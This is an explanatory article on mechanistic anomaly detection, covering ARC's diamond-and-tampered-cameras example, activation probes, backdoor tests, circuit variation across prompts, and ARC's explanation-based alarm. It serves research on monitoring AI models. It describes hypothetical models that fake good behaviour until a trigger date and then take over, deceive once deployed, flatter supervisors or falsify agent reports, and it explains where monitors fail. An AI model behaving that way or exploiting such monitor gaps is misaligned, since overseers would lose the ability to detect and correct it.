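# Telling new inputs from new mechanisms when monitoring the internals of deployed AI models

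## What does an alarm on a model's internal activity look for?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a branch of AI safety research that tries to detect when an AI model produces an output by unusual internal means, even though the output may look ordinary. A developer records the model's internal activity on inputs where its behaviour seems trustworthy, compares this with its activity on new inputs once the model is in use, and raises an alarm when the two differ. The field began in 2022 with work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its main difficulty is that harmless but unfamiliar inputs also change a model's internal activity.

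### Weights, activations and mechanisms

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay the same after release, for every user and every question. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every request. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. Developers design the training process but do not write these algorithms, and in almost all cases they do not understand them.

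A mechanism is the part of this computation that is responsible for a given output on a given input. Researchers can sometimes identify a mechanism as a circuit, a set of connected internal components that carry out an identifiable piece of computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The researchers worked with features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

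The model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so even this short sentence had more than one mechanism behind it. The tracing tools gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, which is a good reason to want an alarm that works without anyone understanding the mechanism it flags.

### The same output for a different reason

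The field's standard example comes from a 2021 report by ARC. A vault holds a diamond, several cameras watch it, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. On one input, the model predicts footage of the diamond in place because the diamond will stay there, while on another it predicts the same footage because a thief will take the diamond and tamper with the cameras. The second case is an example of sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without making the thing they measure good. Inspecting the predicted images will not expose the tampering because they are the same in both cases.

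The model may still reach those images by a different route. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains that the picture normally stays steady because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture does not flicker, but it is now steady because somebody studied the diamond's appearance and built an object to match. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not restore the normal reason. Atoms ordinarily stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. ARC suggests that a robber may be unable, even in principle, to steal the diamond while it goes on appearing "for the normal reason". This suggestion depends heavily on what counts as a "reason", and ARC said at the time that it had no adequate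 definition of an explanation.

Real models do produce similar-looking text through different internal computations. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot readily compute, and added that a person had worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation. Internally, it had divided the 4 from the hint by 5, the number it was about to multiply by, to get 0.8, the intermediate value that would lead to 4. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the written step matched the internal one.

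### The detection task

The detector monitors a function *f*, in practice a neural network with fixed weights. It has a trusted set of inputs, sampled from a trusted distribution on which *f* is assumed to behave normally. The inputs that arrive in use come from an untrusted distribution, which is unlabeled and may mix normal cases with anomalous ones. For each untrusted input *x*, the detector has to decide whether *f* produced the output *f*(*x*) for reasons that also operate on the trusted inputs, or for unusual ones.

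In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) assume a defender in roughly this position, who has the finished weights and a small trusted set but does not know how the model was trained. The defender is looking for mechanistic anomalies. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which the model acts in a seemingly reasonable way, but through anomalous internal mechanisms.

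ARC defines the task mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) measure some property of the output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input *x*\*, the detector should determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the factors that already make *f* vary within the trusted set, and how much comes from something else. ARC planned to do this with a formal explanation of the model's trusted behaviour.

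The task is hard because nobody has labelled examples of tampering yet. With enough of them, a developer could train an ordinary classifier to recognise it. The trusted set is also hard to assemble, because somebody has to vouch that the diamond was really there when the footage shows one.

An unfamiliar input and a new mechanism can each occur without the other. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave three of the four examples below in an interview with Daniel Filan.

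| | Familiar mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The model adds two numbers like those in the trusted set, in its usual way. No alarm. | On an everyday request, the model does what it does once in a billion times: it drops its usual reasoning and causes harm. Alarm. |
| Novel input | The model adds numbers larger than any it has met before, with the same algorithm. No alarm. | A coup of an unprecedented kind takes place, and a model that works as a journalist makes up a story instead of describing what its cameras show. Alarm. |

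A detector of new mechanisms should fire for both cells in the right-hand column and neither cell in the left. Most false alarms come from the lower left cell, where familiar mechanisms process a new input, because almost every input in real use is new in some respect.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes an academic citation with some of the same machinery it uses for sums, even though the two inputs look nothing alike. One feature becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active when the model was about to write the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Not all of the computation was shared. The model first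 has to recognize that addition is the right operation, and the researchers could not say how it does that across such varied text.

Such an alarm does not determine whether an output is harmful. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted footage. One night, the AI stops a thief with a new defence. The diamond appears safe for a reason absent from the trusted set, and ARC concedes that its alarm might flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

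Familiar mechanisms can also cause harm. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) mentions that language models learn to flatter during training, perhaps because flattery influences supervisors without their noticing. If the trusted set already contains flattering answers, flattery will not set off the alarm.

Filan raised the harder case of a model that plans, on every day of its training, to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and that checks the date each morning. On day 50 it runs the same check as always, so it is not obvious that anything new has happened. Xu replied that a changed result should count as a new mechanism, because the check had come out the same way throughout training and any explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to rely on that. Xu acknowledged the drawback that this rule would also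 flag a model that had only seen dates before 2023 and then read that the year was 2024.

### Three kinds of alarm

Most monitors of internal activity built so far are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one specified property. Researchers first used probes to learn what information they could read from a network's internal states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes were later turned into safety monitors, which some developers now run on deployed models. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) scores each token, a word or piece of a word, while the model is still writing. In a replay of attacks on a model, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response.

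A probe looks for a danger that somebody has already described, and even a probe for something as broad as "deception" can be too narrow in practice. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), an established method for building deception probes did poorly across a diverse collection of deception datasets.

A detector of novel inputs does not need a description of the danger. Xu compares it to quality control in a factory where nobody knows what a bad widget looks like. Inspectors can still measure every widget and hold back any that falls several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. In a neural network, the measurements are activations, and the detector flags an input whose activations are far from those of the trusted set. It will tend to flag every case in the lower row of the table, including the harmless sum with large numbers. It can also miss the case in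 the upper right cell if the new mechanism leaves the measured activations looking normal.

Researchers in this field want a detector of new mechanisms. Building one should not require a full understanding of the model, since Keenan and colleagues want it only to detect that an unusual mechanism is active and then flag the case for closer study. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from a novelty detector, because many attempts to build one measure how unusual the activations are. To qualify, it must not raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles in the usual way. Researchers draw this line differently. Keenan and colleagues count novel inputs among the anomalies their method can find, whereas ARC stresses that a model may behave normally on an outlier.

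### Measuring a detector

Each of these alarms computes a score and sounds when the score passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that trigger the alarm. Researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the alarm scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

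A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most real cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The probe has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The AUROC reflects all the normal cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few that score highest, and those can outscore most real cases of falsification.

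To calculate any of these figures, researchers need cases where they know the mechanism was abnormal. Keenan and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. Researchers therefore use backdoors, which are behaviours deliberately trained into a model that appear only when a trigger is present. For example, an image classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane, or because it contains a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has taught the model to associate with that label. The answer is the same either way, as with the diamond, but here the experimenter knows which pictures contain the pattern.

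ARC likes the test because it involves two clearly different mechanisms, works even in tiny models and makes it fairly clear whether a detector succeeded. Having the defender commit to a method before the attacker designs the backdoor can also make the test very demanding.

Backdoors also resemble one of the dangers that motivate the field. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers a model that behaves well in training so that it gets the chance to behave differently later. Like a backdoored model, it would match a well-behaved model on ordinary inputs and differ on rare ones. The analogy is imperfect because this behavior would arise from ordinary training instead of being planted by an adversary, and its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether training was over.

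Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to catch. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reports AUROC scores above 99% for probes on backdoored language models. Anthropic trained the probes without any information about the trigger, using generic pairs of exchanges such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. Anthropic left open whether this result would carry over to models that became deceptive without being trained to.

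Johnston and colleagues add that work on backdoors typically assumes the input contains a rare codeword or pattern, while anomaly detection is supposed to work without that assumption. ARC has proposed more natural tests in which no backdoor is planted. In one, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant of it. Because no backdoor is planted, the experimenter must find another way to establish which explanation is correct.

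## If the weights are fixed and every input is processed differently, what is a new circuit?

A deployed model's weights don't change between requests, so any circuit a detector flags as new was already there when the model processed the trusted set. Either it was inactive on every trusted input, as a backdoor is until its trigger appears, or it was active so rarely that the trusted set missed it, or all its parts were active before but never in this combination.

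New combinations of old parts are probably common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after finetuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in the original training. Some of the models had planted backdoors, so even a deliberately added behaviour may consist largely of old parts.

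Weights can be dormant on a given input because each layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations by its weights, and a weight multiplied by zero contributes nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Some weights respond only to a particular pattern of activations, and contribute nothing when the current activations contain none of it. Others carry the output of a neuron, a unit that adds up its weighted inputs, and have no effect while that output is zero.

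In large language models, whether a neuron is inactive is usually a matter of degree. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons are close to inactive at any moment, but someone has to choose the threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive.

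### Pairs, triples and the level of description

Whether something counts as new depends on how finely we describe what the model does. At the finest level nearly every input is new, because two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, while at the coarsest level nothing is ever new, because the model always carries out the same kinds of multiplication and addition. The answer can change abruptly between these levels, as an invented example shows.

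Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each prompt activates 50 of them at random, and the trusted set contains a million prompts. A detector could raise an alarm when a prompt activates a feature, a pair of features, or a triple that never appears in the trusted set.

| | Possible in the model | Average appearances in the trusted set | Share never seen | Number in one new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
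| Single features | 10,000 | 5,000 | practically none | 50 |
| Pairs | about 50 million | 24.5 | about 2 in 100 billion | 1,225 |
| Triples | about 167 billion | 0.12 | about 89% | 19,600 |

A given triple appears in a prompt with probability (50 × 49 × 48) / (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998), or about 1.18 in ten million. The chance that it appears in none of a million prompts is about e^−0.118, which gives the 89%. A new prompt therefore contains about 17,400 unseen triples. An alarm on unseen triples would go off on every prompt, and an alarm on unseen pairs would go off about once in 36 million prompts, so neither is useful for monitoring.

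With 123 million trusted prompts, the alarm on triples would go off for about 1% of new prompts, which might be tolerable. But about 93% of all sets of four features would still be unseen, so an alarm on those sets would have the same problem.

The table's figures assume that features are active at random, but in a real model some pairs, such as the features for Dallas and Texas, are often active together, and many others rarely are. A trusted set will therefore cover common combinations faster than the table suggests and rare ones more slowly. Features also differ in how often they are active. If one of the 10,000 features were active in only 100 trusted prompts, about 61% of the others would never have been active with it, and a new prompt containing it would include about 30 unseen pairs. The alarm on pairs, which almost never went off in the original example, would go off on nearly every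 prompt containing that feature, regardless of how the model processed the prompt.

The example also treats features that are active at the same time as if they were working together. In a mechanism, some features act on others to produce the output, and counting how often features are active together cannot show whether one acts on another.

### Choosing a unit

There is no agreement on what a detector should count. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training and that the only thing missing is a method for deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. It ends up treating apparent details like this one as the real problem.

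ARC proposed natural tests in which either of two mechanisms can produce the same output, and these tests offer a way to compare candidates. In one, a model writes that a character in a story screams, either because it represents the character as frightened or because it represents the character as excited. In another, a model gives the times of two events as 12:03 and 12:04, either because it represents them as a minute apart or because it represents the later one as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the earlier one.

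Suppose the characters in the trusted stories scream only from fear. In a new story, somebody screams after winning the lottery.

One candidate unit is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of a layer's activations. Distance scores on activations also work at this level, without naming any particular direction. The model may represent fear along one direction and excitement along another. The lottery story would score high on excitement, but so would any trusted story with an excited character who did not scream. The lottery story is new because excitement led to a scream. Excitement and a scream may even have appeared together before, in a story where one character is excited while another screams in fear.

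Researchers also need a way to find the directions. A popular method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries, called learned features, from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the dictionary depends on the data used to train it. Dictionaries made from general training text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries made from chat transcripts had one. A detector that used the general dictionary might miss a change in how the model refuses.

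A dictionary can also be too detailed. If researchers keep making it larger and sparser, they end up with one feature per data point, and then every new input is an anomaly. The most important objection here is that these methods identify active features, not active mechanisms. A mechanism takes features as input and produces features as output, but the weights implement it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms.

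#### Single neurons

Neurons are already part of the network, so using them requires no dictionary. Many researchers had given up on them because one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. In late 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire and at Anthropic argued that this was too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. The share depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata offers the estimate as a rough guide and warns against relying on it.

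Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the Gospel writer and the other about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords.

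That neuron's contribution is easy to read, but it doesn't show which of the two facts the model is recalling. A neuron that promotes the word "screamed" could be active in the same way for fear and for excitement. The finding that neurons are interpretable looks solid for strong activations, but it does not make neurons by themselves a good unit for this purpose.

Tigges and colleagues get closer to an answer by describing each neuron through the circuits it takes part in. Most neurons in their model have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. But a neuron for Colorado also has a rare second role for tornadoes. If a trusted set contained only the Colorado role, the tornado role would be a new mechanism even though the neuron was already known.

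Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so circuits made of neurons need not be unwieldy. But the number of neurons needed can grow with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share for a detector of unfamiliar combinations, because more active neurons form many more pairs and triples.

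#### Components of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the weights themselves. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives a compact account of the resulting components. Each one has an input direction *v*, an output direction *u* and a gate *g*, and on incoming activations *x* it adds

*g* (*v* · *x*) *u*

to the layer's output. It measures how far *x* points along *v*, and if the gate is open it adds a corresponding amount of *u*. A component with excitement as its input and screaming as its output would capture the very link that a list of active features leaves out.

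Many different sets of components could add up to the same weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues impose further conditions. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Those few must also be enough to reproduce the output no matter which of the others are switched off, wholly or partly. During training, an adversarial search looks for the way of switching the others off that damages the output most. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this search seemed important for finding the components that really mattered, which casts some doubt on subnetworks found without it.

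With such components, "new" can mean that a component matters for this output but never mattered on the trusted set. The result of the scream test then depends on how the model has generalised. If one component links fear to screaming and another links excitement to screaming, the model uses a new component on the lottery story. If a single component turns any strong emotion into a scream, this detector finds nothing new there, which might be correct.

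The definition still misses familiar components in an unfamiliar combination, and the evidence for it is early. The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, while Qwen3-32B, the model behind Cammarata's estimate, has about 32 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks of realistic complexity. But Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that the method found fewer live components than neurons in the MLP layers, so a monitor might have fewer things to track.

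### How much circuits vary between prompts

Another option is to trace a separate circuit for each prompt. This also captures links, and could show excitement feeding into the scream. But circuits for what looks like a single task differ a good deal from prompt to prompt.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old language model, makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The book on the table is". They traced circuits for 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with a lot of overlap inside each group and almost none between them. Training a model to use fewer connections did not clearly push it towards one circuit for all templates. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

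Other studies use sentences such as "When Ana and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Ana". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly by whether Ana or Tom comes first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model, both orders share a cluster and the sentences outside it are mostly passive. For arithmetic in the Llama model, questions that begin "how much is" form one cluster and two other phrasings share another. If the trusted set lacked "how much is" questions, an alarm on unfamiliar circuits could go off because a user had reworded a sum.

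That would be a false alarm if the circuits computed the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave models a string of random words, followed by its first five words again, and the models had to supply the sixth word of the string. Only the frequency of the words in the training data varied. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

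The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare-word and common-word prompts also didn't disturb the computation. Even repeated extractions with words of the same frequency gave different circuits.

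Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the models contain redundant pathways. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit has to drop some of them, and slight differences in the data can change which ones it drops. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) supports part of this explanation by showing that, in GPT-2 small, the measured importance of a connection varies between inputs even when researchers calculate it exactly.

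A negative result like this could mean the tests are too weak, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case that really had two mechanisms. They trained small models to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of the models, switching off components confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

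This is good evidence that an unfamiliar circuit is not enough to establish a new mechanism, so the lack of overlap that Wu and colleagues found leaves open whether GPT-2 small handles the two groups of templates differently. The study did not examine features inside a component, though, and the difference between fear and excitement might well lie there.

A monitor could use the transfer test by restricting the model to connections from its trusted circuits and checking whether it still produces the new output. If it doesn't, something outside those circuits was necessary, but if it does, the test shows only that the trusted circuits could have produced the output, not that they did. Compute is also an obstacle, since extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours each. The tracing method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*,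 however, needs only one pass through the model per prompt.

### A causal definition of a changed mechanism

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, define a changed mechanism without any reference to circuits. Their subject is data about the world, such as readings from an industrial plant. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects and give each variable *j* a true value *X\*ⱼ* and a recorded value *Xⱼ*. Normally the true value is a function *fⱼ* of its causes plus some noise, and the record matches it. Two switches, *Zⱼ* and *Wⱼ*, are 0 in the normal case and 1 in an anomaly:

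*X\*ⱼ* = (1 − *Zⱼ*) *fⱼ*(causes, noise) + *Zⱼ* *Oⱼ*

*Xⱼ* = (1 − *Wⱼ*) *X\*ⱼ* + *Wⱼ* *O′ⱼ*

Here *Oⱼ* and *O′ⱼ* are values drawn from outside the normal process. Suhr and colleagues call a change in the true value (*Zⱼ* = 1) a mechanistic anomaly and an error in the record alone (*Wⱼ* = 1) a measurement anomaly. Only a change in the true value can affect later variables, so checking those variables is the way to tell the two apart.

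They tried this on records of New York taxi rides. One ride has a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, but it lasted 0.2 minutes, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. Everything except the distance fits a very short trip, so the distance is a recording error. Another ride covered 1.8 miles in about eight minutes and cost $52. The total charge is consistent with that fare, so the fare was real. The usual relation between distance, time and price did not apply because the ride was charged a flat airport rate.

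If both types of anomaly draw their replacement values from the same distribution, the method cannot tell them apart at a variable that affects no others in the graph, even with unlimited data. At other variables, it can still make mistakes, because a rare but normal value may look like a changed mechanism. It also assumes that anomalies are rare, that no hidden factor influences several variables at once, and that recorded values do not affect anything else. Given the correct graph, it found 90% of the true root causes on a physical test system with medium-sized disturbances. It and all the methods compared with it did poorly on a dataset with weaker disturbances.

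A neural network meets some of these requirements unusually well, because developers know its computational graph exactly and can read every internal value. But nearly all activations feed into later steps, so they are not passive records. The replacement values in the formulas also do not depend on a variable's causes, whereas a backdoor's effect depends on the input that contains the trigger.

The larger obstacle is that the weights are fixed. In an intact network, every neuron computes the same function of its inputs on every request, so *Zⱼ* is always 0 and a mechanistic anomaly in this sense can never happen at the level of neurons.

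The taxi fare suggests how the definition can still be useful. The rule for airport trips existed before that ride. Applying it counted as a change of mechanism because the graph contained distance, time and price but not the type of fare. If the graph had included the type of fare, the same ride would have followed the normal rules. Likewise, a researcher can group a network's activations into broader variables, such as "the character is afraid" and "the character screams", and estimate from the trusted set how one depends on the other. The lottery story breaks that relation even though each neuron still depends on its inputs as before. Whether an input counts as an anomaly therefore depends on which variables the researcher chose.

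ARC avoids having to choose parts of the network by looking at what makes the output vary. A deceptive model might use the same parts to make accurate predictions in training and deliberately false ones once deployed. During training, the predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while its decision to report them honestly stays constant. After deployment, the predictions vary with its strategy. ARC hopes a detector could pick up this difference.

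## How would an alarm based on an explanation of training behaviour work?

In 2022, ARC proposed an alarm that would take the difference between a model's output on a new input and its average output on trusted inputs, *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*], and work out how much of it comes from normal reasons.

Suppose a model predicts the brightness of a camera's picture as 50, plus a term for the lamp in the room, plus a term for anyone interfering with the camera. On the trusted set, the lamp term varies between −10 and 10 and averages zero, while the interference term is always zero, so E[*f*] is 50. On a new input, the model predicts 58. The lamp alone often produces that value, but if the lamp term is 2 this time and the interference term is 6, the normal reasons account for only a quarter of the deviation from 50.

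Nobody can read such terms directly off a real network, so the proposal, by ARC's Paul Christiano, begins with an explanation of the trusted behaviour. In the diamond example, the model keeps predicting millions of pixels that look like a diamond, from matching angles on several cameras, frame after frame. ARC wants an explanation of this pattern that refers only to the weights and the distribution of inputs, not to the training process. Saying that the developer trained the model to match reality, where diamonds stay put, would apply equally to every prediction, so it could not separate normal predictions from abnormal ones. The explanation will differ between models, since one might treat the diamond as a basic object with fixed properties and another might simulate its atoms.

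### Scoring a new input

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear safe. Some may be bad, such as tampering, and the developer doesn't know which. Tampering may even occur occasionally in the trusted set. But the procedure relies on bad reasons being very rare in that set, and a developer who prepares it carefully may be able to say that they are.

1. Find an explanation of why the model so often predicts, on the trusted set, that the diamond will appear safe.
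2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the total probability of bad reasons in the trusted set.
3. Consider the sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms in the explanation and ignores the others. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least a share 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
4. For a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the prediction. That least amount is the input's score, and a low score raises the alarm.

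Taking the minimum makes the procedure cautious. The sub-explanation that contains exactly the good reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour, so it is among the candidates, although nobody knows which one it is. An input's score is therefore at most the amount the good reasons account for, which is zero if tampering alone produced the prediction.

An example shows how much depends on ε. Whenever the diamond appears safe in this example, it does so for exactly one of four reasons. A score of 1 means that every plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for the prediction, and a score of 0 means that at least one does not account for it at all.

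| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share left without this reason | Score if ε = 0.01 | Score if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| A locked door stops the thief | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.099 | 0.901 | 1 | 0, alarm |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0, alarm | 0, alarm |

With ε = 0.01, a sub-explanation has to cover 99% of the trusted cases. Only the full explanation and the one that omits tampering cover that many. Both include the guard, so the alarm goes off only for tampering.

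With ε = 0.1, a sub-explanation has to cover only 0.9, so it can leave out the guard. One candidate leaves out the guard and keeps the tampering, because the procedure accounts for how common each reason is but not whether it is bad. The alarm now goes off in 10% of trusted cases, and 99 out of 100 alarms are false.

A very small ε isn't safe either. With ε = 0.0005, only the full explanation covers enough, and it includes tampering, so tampering gets a score of 1 and no alarm sounds. To choose ε, the developer therefore needs to know roughly how rare tampering is without being able to recognise it.

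When the reasons are separate, as they are here, the procedure amounts to raising an alarm for any reason whose share is at most ε. The explanation matters mainly because it determines what counts as one reason. If it split "a locked door stops the thief" into a thousand kinds of lock and thief, each with a share of 0.0003, even ε = 0.01 would raise an alarm for all of them.

### Many rare reasons

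ARC gives an extreme version of this problem. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond appears safe because of a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. If a new input relies on type 79,927,168, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out that type, so the alarm cannot distinguish the input from tampering. The same is true of every other type, so every trusted input would set off the alarm.

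ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, and suggests two remedies. The first is to use a smaller ε. In this example, an ε of one in two billion would prevent every false alarm, provided that tampering was rarer still. The second applies when an AI uses the model to choose between plans for protecting the diamond. The AI could produce a range of plans whose reasons for success are about as varied as the normal ones. A single sub-explanation can leave out only one of the billion types, so it cannot fail on many different plans at once.

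The remedies look adequate if a few reasons cover almost everything, or if all the reasons are about equally common. A long tail of innocent reasons, some rarer than tampering, would be harder to deal with. ε limits how much any one sub-explanation can leave out, but not how many inputs are left out by at least one sub-explanation.

The same gap affects an estimate that Mark Xu gave in the interview with Filan. Xu considered an alarm that flags anything not seen in the trusted set, applied to new inputs from the same distribution. With a million trusted samples, Xu expected a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, because anything more common would already have appeared. This reasoning works for a single mechanism, but not for many rare ones combined. If a billion mechanisms are equally common, a million samples can include at most 0.1% of them, and at least 99.9% of new inputs will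 use one that the trusted set missed. More trusted data lowers the rate, as Xu says, but a great deal more may be needed.

ARC also restricts what counts as a sub-explanation. Choosing one should be like picking terms from a sum, without labelling individual cases good or bad. Otherwise, for any new input, one could take the full explanation and add "except on this input". The result would still account for all the trusted behaviour, because the new input is not in the trusted set, but it would not account for the new prediction, so every input would score zero. In the table, leaving out the guard on a new night also means leaving out the guard on all the trusted nights, which leaves 9.9% of the behaviour unexplained.

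Even if these problems were solved, the alarm could still flag a new but honest way of protecting the diamond, and such harmless novelty needs a separate solution.

### What ARC means by a heuristic explanation

The procedure needs a more general notion of explanation, because real explanations aren't lists of separate reasons with probabilities attached. Proof is too strict a standard, since ARC does not expect to be able to prove, from the weights of a complex model, that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be there at the next.

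Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, turned to a looser kind of argument that mathematicians already use, in which they treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. A heuristic explanation is an argument of this kind about why a model behaves as it does.

Xu illustrated the idea with two sensors, a camera and a scale. During training, each reports a diamond about half the time. If the two were independent, both would report one in about a quarter of cases, but they both do so in about half. The explanation for the difference is that a real diamond sets off both sensors.

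Suppose also that each sensor misfires 1% of the time when there is no diamond. Both then misfire in 0.005% of all cases, which is about 0.01% of the cases where both report a diamond. Xu suggests requiring an explanation to account for, say, 99.9% of the variation in training. Such an explanation has to include the link from the diamond to both sensors, but it can leave out the coincidence of two misfires. If somebody later makes both sensors misfire, one of the allowed explanations fails to account for the double report, and the alarm goes off.

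The general theory is unfinished. Christiano and colleagues presented finding a heuristic estimator as their main open problem. This procedure would take in heuristic arguments and return an estimate, accepting the intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones. ARC has named causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as another possible definition of an explanation, but expected it to meet similar difficulties.

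ARC later began to call such estimates "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word either, but an example in its *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes the intention fairly clear. Suppose a function takes *n* bits as input, and a simple argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator runs the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling alone would suggest an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero, because it has tested only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs and nothing in the structure indicates that the function also returns 1 on the others. If the function does always return 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and the estimator may give 1 only once it has that explanation.

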